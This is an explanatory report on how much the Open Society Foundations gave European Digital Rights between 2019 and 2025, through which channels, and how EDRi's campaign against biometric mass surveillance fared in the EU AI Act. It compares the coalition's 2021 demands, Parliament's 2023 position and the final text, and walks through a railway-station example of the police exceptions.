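# Open Society Foundations' funding of European Digital Rights and its advocacy on the EU AI Act

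## The funder, the network and the law

European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a Brussels-based network of non-governmental organisations that defend privacy, free expression and other civil rights in the digital world. It coordinated much of civil society's advocacy on the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. EDRi's main demand was a ban on biometric mass surveillance, its term for using people's faces, bodies or other biometric data to watch them in public spaces, whether indiscriminately or by targeting them arbitrarily. The Open Society Foundations (OSF), a group of grant-making bodies founded by the financier George Soros, have long been among EDRi's main funders.

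It is hard to judge whether Open Society Foundations' funding of EDRi affected the AI Act without knowing who within EDRi decides what it asks for and what a foundation can decide when it makes a grant. It also helps to know how EU laws are made, since an outside group can only change a text while it is still being written.

### The network and its Brussels office

Ten privacy and civil liberties groups from seven EU countries founded EDRi at a meeting in Berlin on 8 June 2002, according to the launch announcement, *European Digital Rights launches* (2002). EDRi's anniversary history dates its formal establishment to June 2003. EDRi's former head, Joe McNamee, recalled in vpnMentor's *Interview with Joe McNamee* that the groups founded it because national organisations kept seeing decisions move to the EU level, where nobody spoke for digital rights. McNamee set up the Brussels office in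 2009, after more than a decade at a lobbying firm that worked for Europe's internet service providers.

EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 47 members, 12 affiliates and 9 observer organisations. The members include the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation from the United States. Amnesty International is an observer. OSF is not a member, affiliate or observer. EDRi's *Our Network* requires members to work independently of commercial, industrial and political interests and to be recommended by three existing members. Affiliates are in effect candidates who normally have two years to become full members. Observers are individuals, or organisations that do not fit the membership criteria or work in a very different way. Affiliates and observers can join discussions of strategy and positions, but only members vote.

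Formally, EDRi's members control the association. Under the *Articles of Association of the European Digital Rights International Non-Profit Association* (2024), the General Assembly of members' delegates meets at least once a year and alone defines the association's policies and priorities. It also approves the budget and work plans, elects the board and appoints the executive director. Each member has one vote whatever its size, and a simple majority settles most questions. The board or a tenth of the members may invite outsiders to attend for particular agenda items, so a foundation could attend by invitation but could not vote.

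Between assemblies, the board manages the association. Most of its members must be elected from the delegates of member or affiliate organisations. According to EDRi's *Board*, they act as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers, and cannot vote on matters in which they have a conflict of interest.

The Brussels office does the daily work. It had 19 full-time employees and one part-time employee at the end of 2025. Of the twenty people on the April 2026 staff list, seven work on policy and two on fundraising. The office leads coordination and advocacy at EU level, while members lead on litigation and on mobilising people in their own countries. The General Assembly meets once a year and cannot approve every amendment the office proposes to lawmakers, so the multi-year strategy serves as the office's general mandate. Members and staff developed the 2025–2030 strategy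 through four rounds of feedback in five months. Three quarters of members and affiliates commented, and the General Assembly adopted it in Paris in May 2025. The strategy in force while the EU was writing the AI Act covered 2020 to 2024.

### The Open Society Foundations

Soros's philanthropy began in 1979 with scholarships for Black students at the University of Cape Town and for Eastern European dissidents who wanted to study abroad, according to *Our History* by Open Society Foundations (OSF). By 2018 the annual budget was just over $1 billion. OSF described itself in *Open Society in Spain* (2019) as the world's largest private funder of groups working for human rights, justice and democracy. It had more than 20 national and regional foundations at the time, and just under 10 percent of its funding went to Europe. Those figures predate its reorganisation.

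OSF consists of several bodies, so any total of its funding has to count them all. EDRi's accounts have listed two of them separately. One is the Open Society Initiative for Europe (OSIFE), which made grants in the EU and the Western Balkans from an office in Barcelona from 2013, according to an OSF statement on Catalonia. *Open Society Initiative for Europe 2015* (OSF, 2017) describes OSIFE as the largest OSF programme in Europe but not the only one. The other is the Open Society Justice Initiative (OSJI), which supports and brings legal action against human rights abuses by states and companies, according to OSF's *How we work*. EDRi's 2025 accounts have one line for OSF and another for OSJI. OSF says in its guidance for applicants that organisations often hold grants from several of its programmes at once, and that it tries to merge these where feasible.

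OSF's interest in digital rights predates the AI Act. In 2013 it ran a grant programme for policies that protect free expression, privacy and due process online, and the site fundsforNGOs reposted the call. One priority was the tendency of private firms, such as internet providers, to police their users without the disclosure duties that bind public authorities. On AI, OSF joined nine other philanthropies in an initiative whose aims include AI that protects democracy and people's rights and freedoms, and AI innovation in the public interest, according to OSF's *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative*.

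Those aims are broad and few people would object to them, but individual grants are more specific. DevelopmentAid's *Europe and Central Asia* (2025) reproduces an OSF grant entry for $200,000 to a British grantee in 2022–2023 "to promote reforms on AI regulation, technical standards and tech accountability" through legal research. A second DevelopmentAid entry records $220,000 over two years for Data Rights, to work for a digital sphere in which all actors are accountable. Neither grant went to EDRi, but they show that OSF was openly paying European groups to change the rules on AI while the EU was negotiating them. OSF also has its own advocacy team, which works with its partners to take issues to governments.

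According to OSF's *How we fund*, Open Society Foundations (OSF) gives the vast majority of its grants to organisations it approaches directly, and in most cases it will not provide more than a third of an organisation's budget.

### How a foundation grant works

A core grant, also called general support, funds an organisation's work as a whole, and the organisation decides how to spend it. A project grant is tied to a stated purpose. EDRi has received both from the MacArthur Foundation, an American philanthropy. The foundation's *European Digital Rights* lists $600,000 of general operating support over three years from 2024, which EDRi could spend on salaries, rent or a campaign on facial recognition. It also lists $20,000 in 2024 for a single civil society summit on tech policy in Brussels.

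MacArthur's core grant to EDRi is only for general operating support, according to the last sentence of the grant description. The rest of the description covers EDRi's work, including AI governance and contesting biometric mass surveillance, so a reader could easily mistake the grant for one to fight facial recognition.

OSF money can also reach EDRi's members through EDRi, which passes on some of its income in small grants. In 2025 OSJI paid specifically for grants to members working on secure communications. EDRi used its own unrestricted funds for another set of grants, to strengthen members' organisations.

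An award is the whole sum that a funder commits, often over several years, while yearly income is the part that the recipient books in one year, so adding the two would count the same money twice. Ford Foundation's *European Digital Rights* records an award of $1.5 million from January 2024 to December 2028, of which Ford approved $1.2 million in November 2023 and added $300,000 the following July. An even split would be $300,000 a year, but EDRi's accounts for 2025 show €154,839 from Ford, which is far less at any recent exchange rate. Funders can pay in unequal instalments, and recipients can book income as they spend it, so dividing an award by its years gives only a rough guide to yearly income.

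A funder's list of grants and a recipient's accounts can disagree without either being wrong. In its list of OSIFE grants for 2015, OSF counted a grant as awarded on the day one of its signatories first signed the grant letter, but the money may have arrived in a different year. OSF also left out a small number of grants at the grantees' request.

Foundation money also passes through pooled funds, which collect from several foundations and make grants in their own names. Thirteen foundations backed the European AI Fund (2023), which later became the European AI & Society Fund, and the Network of European Foundations hosted it in Brussels. It gave civil society groups money and other help to build their capacity for policy work on AI. A recipient records the pooled fund as the source of its grant, so readers have to look up the fund's contributors to identify the foundations behind it.

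The funder chooses whom to approach, how much to offer, for how long, and whether to renew. With a project grant, it also agrees the purpose and can ask for the money back if the recipient spends it on something else. Grantees normally send narrative and financial reports. American foundations also have their own legal requirements, on which EDRi's board, managers and finance staff took a refresher course in 2025. OSF handles some lobbying money separately, by recommending grants to a sister organisation with 501(c)(4) status, a US tax category for non-profits that may lobby more freely than charities.

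EDRi also has rules about the funding it accepts. According to EDRi's *Funding*, new grants should be compatible with its values, strategy and priorities. Under its *Fundraising policy*, EDRi accepts only support that it can disclose publicly. It also caps total corporate donations at 30 percent of its yearly budget and any single corporate donation at 7.5 percent of the previous year's income. The funding page gives no such cap for foundations, which supplied about 72 percent of EDRi's income in 2025. The nearest equivalent is OSF's practice of staying below a third of a grantee's budget. None of this stops a funder from favouring groups whose plans it already likes, or a grantee from considering grant renewal when it makes its plans.

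### How the EU made the AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for, and the European Commission divides those uses into four levels of risk. The law bans practices in the highest level, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or helps decide on visas, stay legal but must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to transparency requirements. Most other AI, such as spam filters, faces no new rules. Separate provisions cover general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks.

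For a campaign against biometric surveillance, the boundary between the Act's top two levels, banned and high-risk, mattered most. Remote biometric identification is the Act's term for identifying people at a distance by comparing their biometric data with a database, either live or afterwards. Police may not use it where it is banned, apart from any exceptions in the text, but they may use it where it is classed as high-risk if the system meets the requirements. Moving a practice from one level to the other, or widening an exception by a few words, changes what police can do in a public square.

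The Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal for an EU law. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each adopt a position. Negotiators from all three then settle the final text in closed meetings known as the trilogue, after which Parliament and Council must both approve it. The dates below come from the Commission, the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* and the Austrian regulator RTR.

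| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its position |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |
| 9 December 2023 | Trilogue ends in a provisional agreement |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament passes the Act |
| 21 May 2024 | Council adopts it |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans start to apply |
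| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models start to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act becomes generally applicable, with exceptions |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start to apply in sensitive areas, including biometrics |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start to apply to AI inside regulated products |

The last two dates come from an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules. Under the original Act, the rules for sensitive areas were due on 2 August 2026 and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. Parliament passed the amending law on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported, and it entered into force on 27 July. The Omnibus also added a ninth ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people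 without their consent.

Outside groups can try to influence such a law at every stage, though the means differ. Before the Commission publishes a proposal, groups send letters to the officials drafting it and answer consultations. In July 2025, EDRi and more than 50 other signatories signed a letter urging the Commission not to reopen or delay the AI Act, according to Open Future's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). The Commission still proposed a delay four months later.

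Parliament is more open because any member can propose amendments and members answer to voters. EDRi says that in June 2023 its campaign gave lawmakers over 250,000 signatures supporting a ban on biometric mass surveillance. The Council is harder to reach from Brussels because national governments shape its positions, so a network with members in many capitals has an advantage over a single office.

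Outsiders have the least opportunity to influence a law during the trilogue. They are not in the room, so they work through sympathetic negotiators and the press. As the AI Act trilogue was starting, Sarah Chander of EDRi argued in a Euronews article, *All eyes on EU* (Chander, 2023), that the rules on police use of AI for surveillance were the central issue. Before the 2026 trilogue on the Omnibus, campaigners again wrote to the members of Parliament and to Cyprus, which then chaired the Council. They objected to both the Commission's procedure and the substance, as Amnesty International's *Open Letter* shows.

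Work on the Act continues after its adoption. The Commission writes guidelines on what the bans mean, national authorities decide how strictly to enforce them, and European standards bodies draft the technical standards for high-risk systems. Companies don't have to follow those standards, but the Commission calls them "decisive for legal certainty". In August 2024, the month the Act entered into force, the European AI & Society Fund published *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues, 2024), a guide to enforcement for civil society groups and the foundations that fund them. All five authors worked at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, an EDRi member, and Iwańska now sits on EDRi's board.

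## How much OSF gave EDRi, and through which channels

OSF bodies gave EDRi about €1.4 million between 2019 and 2025, excluding 2023, which was 14 percent of EDRi's income over those six years. Their share was about a fifth from 2020 to 2022, while the Commission drafted the AI Act and Parliament and the Council began work on it. It was 7 percent in 2024, the year the Act became law.

### Yearly income from OSF bodies

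EDRi lists each foundation's contribution in its annual reports. The figures below run from EDRi's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) to the report for 2025.

| Year | OSF | Other OSF bodies | All OSF bodies | EDRi's total income | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | €168,440 | – | €168,440 | €926,099 | 18% |
| 2020 | €219,355 | – | €219,355 | €1,131,657 | 19% |
| 2021 | €164,190 | €108,383 (OSIFE) | €272,573 | €1,370,718 | 20% |
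| 2022 | €243,739 | €143,412 (OSIFE) | €387,151 | €1,874,099 | 21% |
| 2024 | €116,718 | €33,432 (OSJI) | €150,150 | €2,148,620 | 7% |
| 2025 | €108,937 | €105,876 (OSJI) | €214,813 | €2,467,057 | 9% |

EDRi published the 2020 figures before its audit, but the total it gave for that year in its next report differs by only €18.

Counting only the line named "Open Society Foundations" would lower the share from 21 to 13 percent for 2022 and from 9 to 4 percent for 2025.

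Between 2020 and 2022, EDRi's funding from OSF bodies rose by 76 percent and its total income by 66 percent, so OSF's share of that income hardly changed. Even at its peak, the share was well below OSF's usual limit of one third of a grantee's budget.

The table has no row for 2023. EDRi (2024) announced its annual report for that year without giving financial figures. EDRi's income in 2023 was probably a little over €2 million. Its *Annual Report 2024* says income passed €2 million for the second time in the network's history, and it had not reached that level by 2022. The amount that came from OSF in 2023 is unknown, which is an unfortunate gap because the AI Act trilogue took place that year.

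None of these sums is specific to work on the AI Act. In 2021, for example, EDRi spent €457,166 on advocacy of all kinds. That year it also worked on the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and on EU rules about terrorist content. EDRi's accounts do not show which campaigns each funder's money paid for, so OSF's €272,573 cannot be reliably divided among them.

### The awards behind the yearly figures

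EDRi's accounts also give only one sum per OSF body per year, without the date, length or type (core or project) of each award. Those details would have to come from OSF's grants database, where no entry for EDRi has been found. This report therefore lists no individual OSF award except OSJI's 2025 contribution, for which EDRi reports a purpose.

Dividing an award evenly over its length gives a good estimate of what EDRi booked each year for some of Ford's earlier grants, but not for others. The Ford Foundation gave EDRi $300,000 of general support for March 2019 to February 2021. Spread evenly, that is $125,000 for the ten months in 2019 and $150,000 for 2020. At exchange rates of about $1.12 and $1.14 to the euro, EDRi would have booked roughly €112,000 in 2019 and €132,000 in 2020. It booked €114,936 and €135,270, both within 3% of the estimates.

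The same method overestimates the figure for 2021. The Ford Foundation's next award was $250,000 for March 2021 to May 2022. Ten months of that plus the last two months of the previous award comes to about $192,000, or some €162,000, but EDRi booked only €129,407. Part of the reason may be that Ford approved the award in two steps, $200,000 in July 2020 and $50,000 in February 2021. It also approved the following award, $302,000 for June 2022 to August 2023, in two steps, adding about a third of it ($102,000) in May 2022.

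Lists of awards can also be incomplete. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of technology projects, lists only one award to EDRi from Luminate, a philanthropy in the Omidyar Group. It was for $550,000 and is dated 2019. But EDRi booked about €625,000 from Luminate between 2019 and 2021, which is more than $550,000 at any exchange rate of those years, so there must have been at least one more award. An OSF award found in a similar directory would need the same check against EDRi's accounts.

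### Other large funders

OSF was EDRi's largest funder in 2019, when Luminate had only just started giving. Luminate gave more than OSF in the next two years, by less than €3,000 in 2020 and about €9,000 in 2021, even counting OSIFE's money as OSF's. In 2022, OSF bodies together were again the largest funder.

The table compares them with EDRi's other main foundation donors in 2019–2021 and 2024–2025. Adessium is Dutch and Stiftung Mercator is German. The last two rows are pooled funds. A dash means EDRi listed no contribution.

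| Funder | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSF bodies | €168,440 | €219,355 | €272,573 | €150,150 | €214,813 |
| Luminate | €121,203 | €222,294 | €281,544 | €118,241 | €71,305 |
| Ford | €114,936 | €135,270 | €129,407 | €169,254 | €154,839 |
| Adessium | €147,549 | €135,564 | €120,676 | €232,500 | €140,000 |
| MacArthur | – | – | – | €226,840 | €126,571 |
| Mercator | – | – | €34,800 | €153,393 | €192,915 |
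| Civitates | €46,788 | €72,822 | €40,623 | €149,000 | €67,902 |
| European AI & Society Fund | – | – | €19,979 | €116,390 | €128,434 |

By 2024 OSF had become a mid-sized funder among EDRi's many donors. Adessium, MacArthur, Ford, Mercator and the Network of European Foundations each gave more than the OSF bodies combined. The Omidyar organisations (Luminate, Omidyar Network and the AI Collaborative) also gave more than OSF if they are grouped in the same way, with a total of about €182,000 that year.

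OSF bodies moved back up to third among the foundations in 2025, behind the Network of European Foundations (€240,000) and Aspiration (€225,510). The largest single contribution that year was €250,000 from a company, Vodafone Germany, according to EDRi.

EDRi depends less on any one funder than it used to. Its largest funder in 2021, Luminate, supplied just over 20 percent of that year's income, while its largest in 2024, Adessium, supplied 11 percent. But EDRi still depends on foundations as a group, which provided 68 percent of its income in 2019 and 82 percent in 2024.

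### Pooled funds

Some OSF money may have reached EDRi indirectly, most likely through the European AI & Society Fund. Granted AI, a search site for grants, lists OSF among thirteen foundations behind the fund, and the fund's own count of its backers is also thirteen. But the site is a secondary source and doesn't give dates or amounts for OSF's contributions, so the evidence shows only that OSF probably contributed to the fund at some point.

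The sums are unlikely to be large. If all thirteen foundations had contributed equally, OSF's share of the fund's 2025 grant to EDRi would have been just under €10,000. They almost certainly did not, but OSF would have had to supply most of the fund's money for its share to be large.

Civitates is a joint initiative of European foundations for democracy and solidarity. Its *Annual Report 2023* (2024) describes supporting "broad-based civil society coalitions" as one of the initiative's principles, and EDRi fits that description well. Civitates' grants to EDRi can't be counted as OSF money because it is unconfirmed whether OSF paid into the initiative.

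If every euro EDRi received from these two funds had come from OSF, which is certainly false, OSF's share of EDRi's income would have been 19 percent in 2024 and 17 percent in 2025, instead of 7 and 9 percent. Even these upper limits are slightly below the share that OSF bodies supplied directly in 2020. They exclude the separate line for the Network of European Foundations, because EDRi does not name the programme or the foundations behind that money.

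If money given through pooled funds counts as support for EDRi, then the Ford and MacArthur foundations, like OSF, would support it both directly and through those funds. Ford approved a three-year grant of $450,000 to the European AI & Society Fund in May 2025. MacArthur Foundation's *Network of European Foundations* lists $500,000 for the same fund over two years from 2025, and $200,000 for Civitates. Adding pooled money to OSF's total alone would overstate OSF's importance relative to the other two foundations.

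### Grants to EDRi's members

OSF's direct grants to EDRi's members are probably a bigger omission than the pooled funds. EDRi's accounts do not include these grants because they never pass through the Brussels office.

The Austrian member epicenter.works received €158,913 from OSF in 2023, more than all OSF bodies together gave the Brussels office in 2024. In the Netherlands, Bits of Freedom's *Our finances* lists OSF among the organisation's 2023 funders, along with a separate project grant from OSF's New Executives Fund. Calculating a total for the network would require each year's accounts from all 47 members, many of which are small volunteer groups.

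EDRi members can also receive pooled money. The European AI & Society Fund's *Grantee Database* lists a two-year grant of €105,000, starting in January 2026, to Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German member that brings legal cases on civil rights. The grant is for work on AI transparency and on holding large technology companies to EU law.

Adding EDRi's income to its members' income can count the same money twice, because they also pay each other. Besides its OSF grant, epicenter.works recorded €7,000 from EDRi in 2023. EDRi was receiving money from several foundations, so some of that €7,000 may have come from OSF. Bits of Freedom also received project money from EDRi, for a campaign on platform regulation. Members in turn pay fees to EDRi (€121,124 in 2025, including observers' fees), and may pay them partly out of their own foundation grants. The safest estimate of OSF's support for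 the network would add its grants to EDRi's Brussels office to its direct grants to members, and leave out payments between EDRi and its members.

EDRi's own grants to members were small during the AI Act negotiations. They came to nearly €53,000 in 2021 and €53,000 in 2023, then rose to €85,300 in 2024 and more than €200,000 in 2025. Some early grants paid for work on AI. According to EDRi (2023), one funded a report by the British member Statewatch on EU spending on AI at borders and on how far the proposed Act would regulate it. EDRi also helped pay for a paper on automated decision-making by Digitale Gesellschaft in Switzerland, published in February 2022. EDRi does not specify which funders' money it used for either publication.

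The 2025 OSJI money is much easier to trace. It paid for secure-communications grants to four EDRi members, in Germany, Austria, Greece and the Czech Republic, and these grants were not for work on AI. One subject was SS7, an old signalling system that phone networks use to connect calls and texts, which has well-known security holes.

Those grants probably used only part of OSJI's €105,876. Of the about €200,000 that EDRi passed on in 2025, more than €100,000 went to work on platforms, and six grants of €6,000 to €10,000 went to strengthening members' organisations. That leaves very roughly €40,000 to €65,000 for secure communications. EDRi does not report what the rest of OSJI's contribution paid for.

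OSF also worked with EDRi in ways that involved no grant. In 2022 EDRi ran an online forum on discrimination in AI with the news site Euractiv and the Open Society European Policy Institute, then OSF's policy office in Brussels. EU policy-makers, academics and civil society groups took part. An event like this gives a network publicity and access, which a table of yearly income does not capture.

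### OSF's withdrawal from Europe

OSF began cutting its European grant-making in 2023, as part of a wider reorganisation. In its review of that year, epicenter.works wrote that digital policy work had lost one of its largest sources of funding when OSF withdrew from Europe.

The fall in EDRi's income from OSF fits the timing of OSF's withdrawal from Europe. OSF bodies gave EDRi €387,151 in 2022 and €150,150 in 2024, a drop of 61 percent. OSIFE, which made grants specifically in Europe, gave €143,412 in 2022 but no longer appeared in the 2024 accounts, as one would expect from a funder leaving the region. The main OSF line fell by just over half. OSJI, which is new in the 2024 accounts, offset only €33,432 of these losses.

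OSF's reorganisation may not have caused the fall in its funding of EDRi. There is no figure for 2023, so it is unclear whether the fall came suddenly after the reorganisation or had begun before it. An award may have run out. Luminate's contribution also fell by 58 percent between 2021 and 2024, so EDRi could lose more than half of a large funder's money for reasons unrelated to OSF's reorganisation. epicenter.works recorded €158,913 from OSF in the same year that it described the withdrawal. Foundations often pay out existing awards after they stop making new ones, so a decision taken in 2023 could show up in a grantee's accounts a year or two later.

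EDRi attributed its 2024 income largely to renewed multi-year grants from Ford, MacArthur, Adessium and the European AI & Society Fund. It listed OSF separately, among the foundations that gave "continuing support". That wording is equally consistent with an older award still paying out and a new one-year grant.

Despite the OSF cut, EDRi's total income was 15 percent higher in 2024 than in 2022. MacArthur, which EDRi did not list as a donor for 2022, gave €226,840 in 2024, almost as much as the OSF bodies had cut from their funding.

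OSF did not leave altogether. According to a statement reproduced on humanrightsdefenders.blog, it committed money to new programmes, including one for human rights cases in national and international courts, and promised more in 2025. That year, OSF bodies gave EDRi 43 percent more than in 2024. The whole increase came from OSJI, while the main OSF line fell by another 7 percent.

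## What EDRi campaigned for and what became law

Between 2020 and 2022, when OSF bodies supplied about a fifth of its income, EDRi built two overlapping coalitions on AI. One, Reclaim Your Face, campaigned publicly for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. The other worked on the whole AI Act and dealt mainly with lawmakers. Parliament backed most of their demands in June 2023. The final Act kept fewer of them, and its widest exceptions are for police, border authorities and security services.

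### Reclaim Your Face

The campaign began in November 2020. It had 39 member organisations by 17 February 2021, according to EDRi's *New ECI calls Europeans to stand together* (2021), and 76 by August 2022. EDRi staff coordinated it from Brussels, while groups such as the Chaos Computer Club in Germany and Homo Digitalis in Greece led it in their own countries.

Its main tool was a European Citizens' Initiative, an official EU petition. The European Commission must respond to any initiative that collects a million valid signatures within the time limit, with minimum numbers in at least seven countries, but it does not have to propose a law. The Commission registered this one on 7 January 2021 (European Commission, 2021). According to Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?*, the organisers wanted a law against biometric identification and profiling in publicly accessible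 spaces, including online, by companies as well as public authorities. This went much further than the Commission's earlier white paper on AI, which had treated remote biometric identification as high-risk rather than as something to ban.

The initiative closed on 1 August 2022 with about 8 percent of the million signatures it needed, even though the Commission had extended the collection period from 12 months to more than 17 because of the pandemic. Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022) puts the final count at "almost 80 thousand", and EDRi's *Annual Report* for 2022 puts it at over 78,000. Almost 30,000 came from Germany. According to Reclaim Your Face's *Privacy Policy*, EDRi did not send the signatures to the Commission and later deleted them all.

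The organisers pointed out that only six of the 90 initiatives ever started had reached a million signatures. All six had used targeted advertising on social media, which Reclaim Your Face refused to do because it was campaigning for privacy. Fewer than a third of the 250,000 signatures that EDRi says it took to lawmakers in June 2023 could have come from the citizens' initiative.

The campaign did better with politicians than with the public. Early in 2021, 280 members of the European Parliament voted for an amendment calling for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, according to EDRi's *Annual Report* (2022). That October, more than half of Parliament backed a ban on its use by police, in a non-binding report. Germany's new government promised in November 2021 to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces. The governments of Portugal and Serbia withdrew draft laws that would have allowed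 biometric video surveillance. The campaign counts all of these among its successes.

### Who paid for Reclaim Your Face

The Reclaim Your Face campaign's funding statement, *Transparency*, lists EDRi staff time, public donations to EDRi for the campaign, "relevant grant funding from EDRi", and time and materials from partner groups and volunteers. It does not name OSF or any other foundation, and refers readers to EDRi's funding page for the sources of EDRi's money.

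EU rules also required the organisers to declare the support they received for the citizens' initiative. They declared €46,786 between October 2020 and August 2021. EDRi gave €44,786 of it in five payments, and Digitalcourage, a German member, gave the other €2,000. The list ends a year before signature collection ended, so the final total may have been higher.

EDRi's declared payments in 2021 came to €25,730, just under 2 percent of its income that year. Staff time probably cost it more. OSF grants may have covered part of either expense through EDRi's general budget, but neither the funding statement nor the declarations link the campaign to a particular grant.

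### The coalition on the AI Act

In January 2021, before there was a draft of the Act, EDRi and 61 other groups wrote to the Commission asking for "red lines", uses of AI that the law should ban. In April, 56 groups signed a second letter, about biometric mass surveillance. The Commission's proposal later that month included four bans. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), they covered subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, certain kinds of social scoring and some live biometric identification by police.

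The coalition set out its demands in a joint statement on 30 November 2021. Nine organisations drafted it, including EDRi and three of its members: Access Now, Bits of Freedom and the Panoptykon Foundation. EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) puts the number of signatories besides EDRi at 119, while EDRi's annual report gives a total of "over 115". The signatories included the Open Society European Policy Institute, OSF's policy office in Brussels. OSF therefore publicly supported the demands and also funded the network that coordinated them.

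The signatories called for full bans on:

- social scoring
- remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, whoever uses it
- emotion recognition
- discriminatory biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by their faces or bodies
- AI physiognomy, which claims to read people's character from their appearance
- systems that predict crime
- profiling and risk assessment of migrants

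They also wanted every organisation that uses a high-risk system to publish a fundamental rights impact assessment, an analysis of how the system could affect people's rights. These organisations would also have to register such systems in a public database. People affected by AI would gain a right to an explanation and to a remedy in court. Other demands concerned access for disabled people, energy use and the role of technical standards. The statement was a minimum that all signatories could accept, and some wanted more.

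The coalition then set out these demands as proposed amendments in 15 papers. Access Now led the drafting on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. The first draft report from Parliament's lead committees, in 2022, already contained a ban on predictive policing and new duties for users of high-risk systems. In May 2022, after meetings with campaigners and an open letter from 53 organisations, both members leading Parliament's work on the Act publicly supported a ban on biometric surveillance. One of them, the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache, said he would submit the amendments himself. By September, 24 members of the lead committees were calling for a ban on remote biometric identification.

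Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, which banned live identification in public spaces without exceptions. The position still let police identify people from recorded footage if a judge agreed, and it left most uses of AI at borders legal. EDRi therefore overstated the result when it later wrote that the position "upheld all of the fundamental rights demands of civil society".

From then on, the coalition mostly defended Parliament's text against the governments. As the trilogue began, 150 organisations published a new statement, according to EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people's rights* (2023). Before the negotiators met on 24 October, EDRi, Access Now and ten other groups urged Tudorache and his co-negotiator, Brando Benifei, to keep Parliament's protections, including its limits on police use of AI. Access Now's *EU* (2023) reproduces their letter. The negotiators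 reached their deal on 9 December.

### Demands, Parliament's position and the final text

The table compares the 2021 demands with the amendments Parliament adopted in June 2023 and with the Act as passed in 2024. Article 5, which contains the bans, is on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Issue | Demand, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live remote biometric identification | Full ban in publicly accessible spaces | Full ban in publicly accessible spaces | Banned only for police, with three exceptions (Article 5(1)(h)) |
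| Retrospective remote biometric identification | Full ban in publicly accessible spaces | Banned, except for police investigating a serious crime with a judge's approval | High-risk; police generally need approval (Article 26(10)) |
| Predictive policing | Full ban | Ban on predictions based on profiling or personality traits | Ban on predictions about a person based *solely* on profiling or personality traits (Article 5(1)(d)) |
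| Emotion recognition | Full ban | Ban in policing, border management, work and education | Ban in work and education, except for medical or safety reasons (Article 5(1)(f)) |
| Biometric categorisation | Ban if discriminatory | Ban for sensitive or protected traits | Ban on inferring listed traits such as race or religion, with an exception for police (Article 5(1)(g)) |
| Migration and borders | Ban on profiling and risk assessment | Mostly high-risk | High-risk (Annex III), with registration hidden from the public (Article 49(4)) |
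| National security | Not in the 2021 list | No exemption | Exempt (Article 2(3)) |
| Fundamental rights impact assessments | Required of all users of high-risk systems, and published | Required of nearly all users | Required mainly of public bodies and private providers of public services (Article 27) |
| Remedies | Explanation and a remedy in court | Complaint, explanation and court action against regulators | Complaint to a regulator (Article 85) and explanation of some decisions (Article 86) |

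The 2024 Act has eight bans, twice as many as the Commission proposed. Three of the four added bans, on crime prediction, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, were on the coalition's list, although they are narrower than it wanted. The fourth prohibits building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photos from the internet or security cameras. It was not on the list, but groups in Reclaim Your Face had filed complaints about this practice against the American company Clearview AI, which Italy and Greece each fined €20 million in 2022.

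The coalition had the most success in restricting AI used by employers and schools, and the least in restricting AI used by the state. An employer may not use software to read workers' emotions from their faces, for example, but a border guard may use it on an asylum seeker if the system meets the high-risk rules. The Act does not apply at all to systems used exclusively for national security, even if a private company runs them.

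The white paper classed live remote biometric identification as high-risk, and the Act bans it with exceptions. Retrospective identification stayed high-risk, so police barred from searching for someone in a live video feed may be able to search for the same person in the recording.

### A murder suspect at the railway station

To see how the police exceptions work, suppose police believe a man wanted for murder will pass through a city's main railway station this week. They want to connect the station's cameras to live facial recognition.

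Police need a national law that allows live identification before they can use it, because the Act does not itself authorise it. Each country decides whether to permit it and for which purposes and crimes, and may also adopt stricter rules.

The purpose must then fit one of the Act's three exceptions. Police may use the system to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life. They may also use it to find a suspect in a crime listed in Annex II, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country. Annex II includes murder but not pickpocketing.

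Before switching the system on, the police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database. A court or an independent authority must also approve the search as necessary and proportionate. The court or authority must limit the search to what is strictly necessary in time, place and the people sought, so an open-ended search across a whole city would be hard to justify.

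In an emergency, police may start using the system before they have approval, as long as they ask for it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. They may also register the system late, but the text has no similar allowance for the impact assessment.

If the system finds a match, police may use it only to confirm the identity of the man they are looking for. They may not arrest him, or take any other decision that harms him legally, based on the match alone. Afterwards they notify two national authorities, which report to the Commission each year. The Commission's public reports contain combined figures and leave out sensitive operational details.

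These safeguards are substantial, but finding one man still requires the cameras to scan the face of everyone who walks through the station. EDRi wanted a ban without exceptions because it objected to this blanket capture of biometric data.

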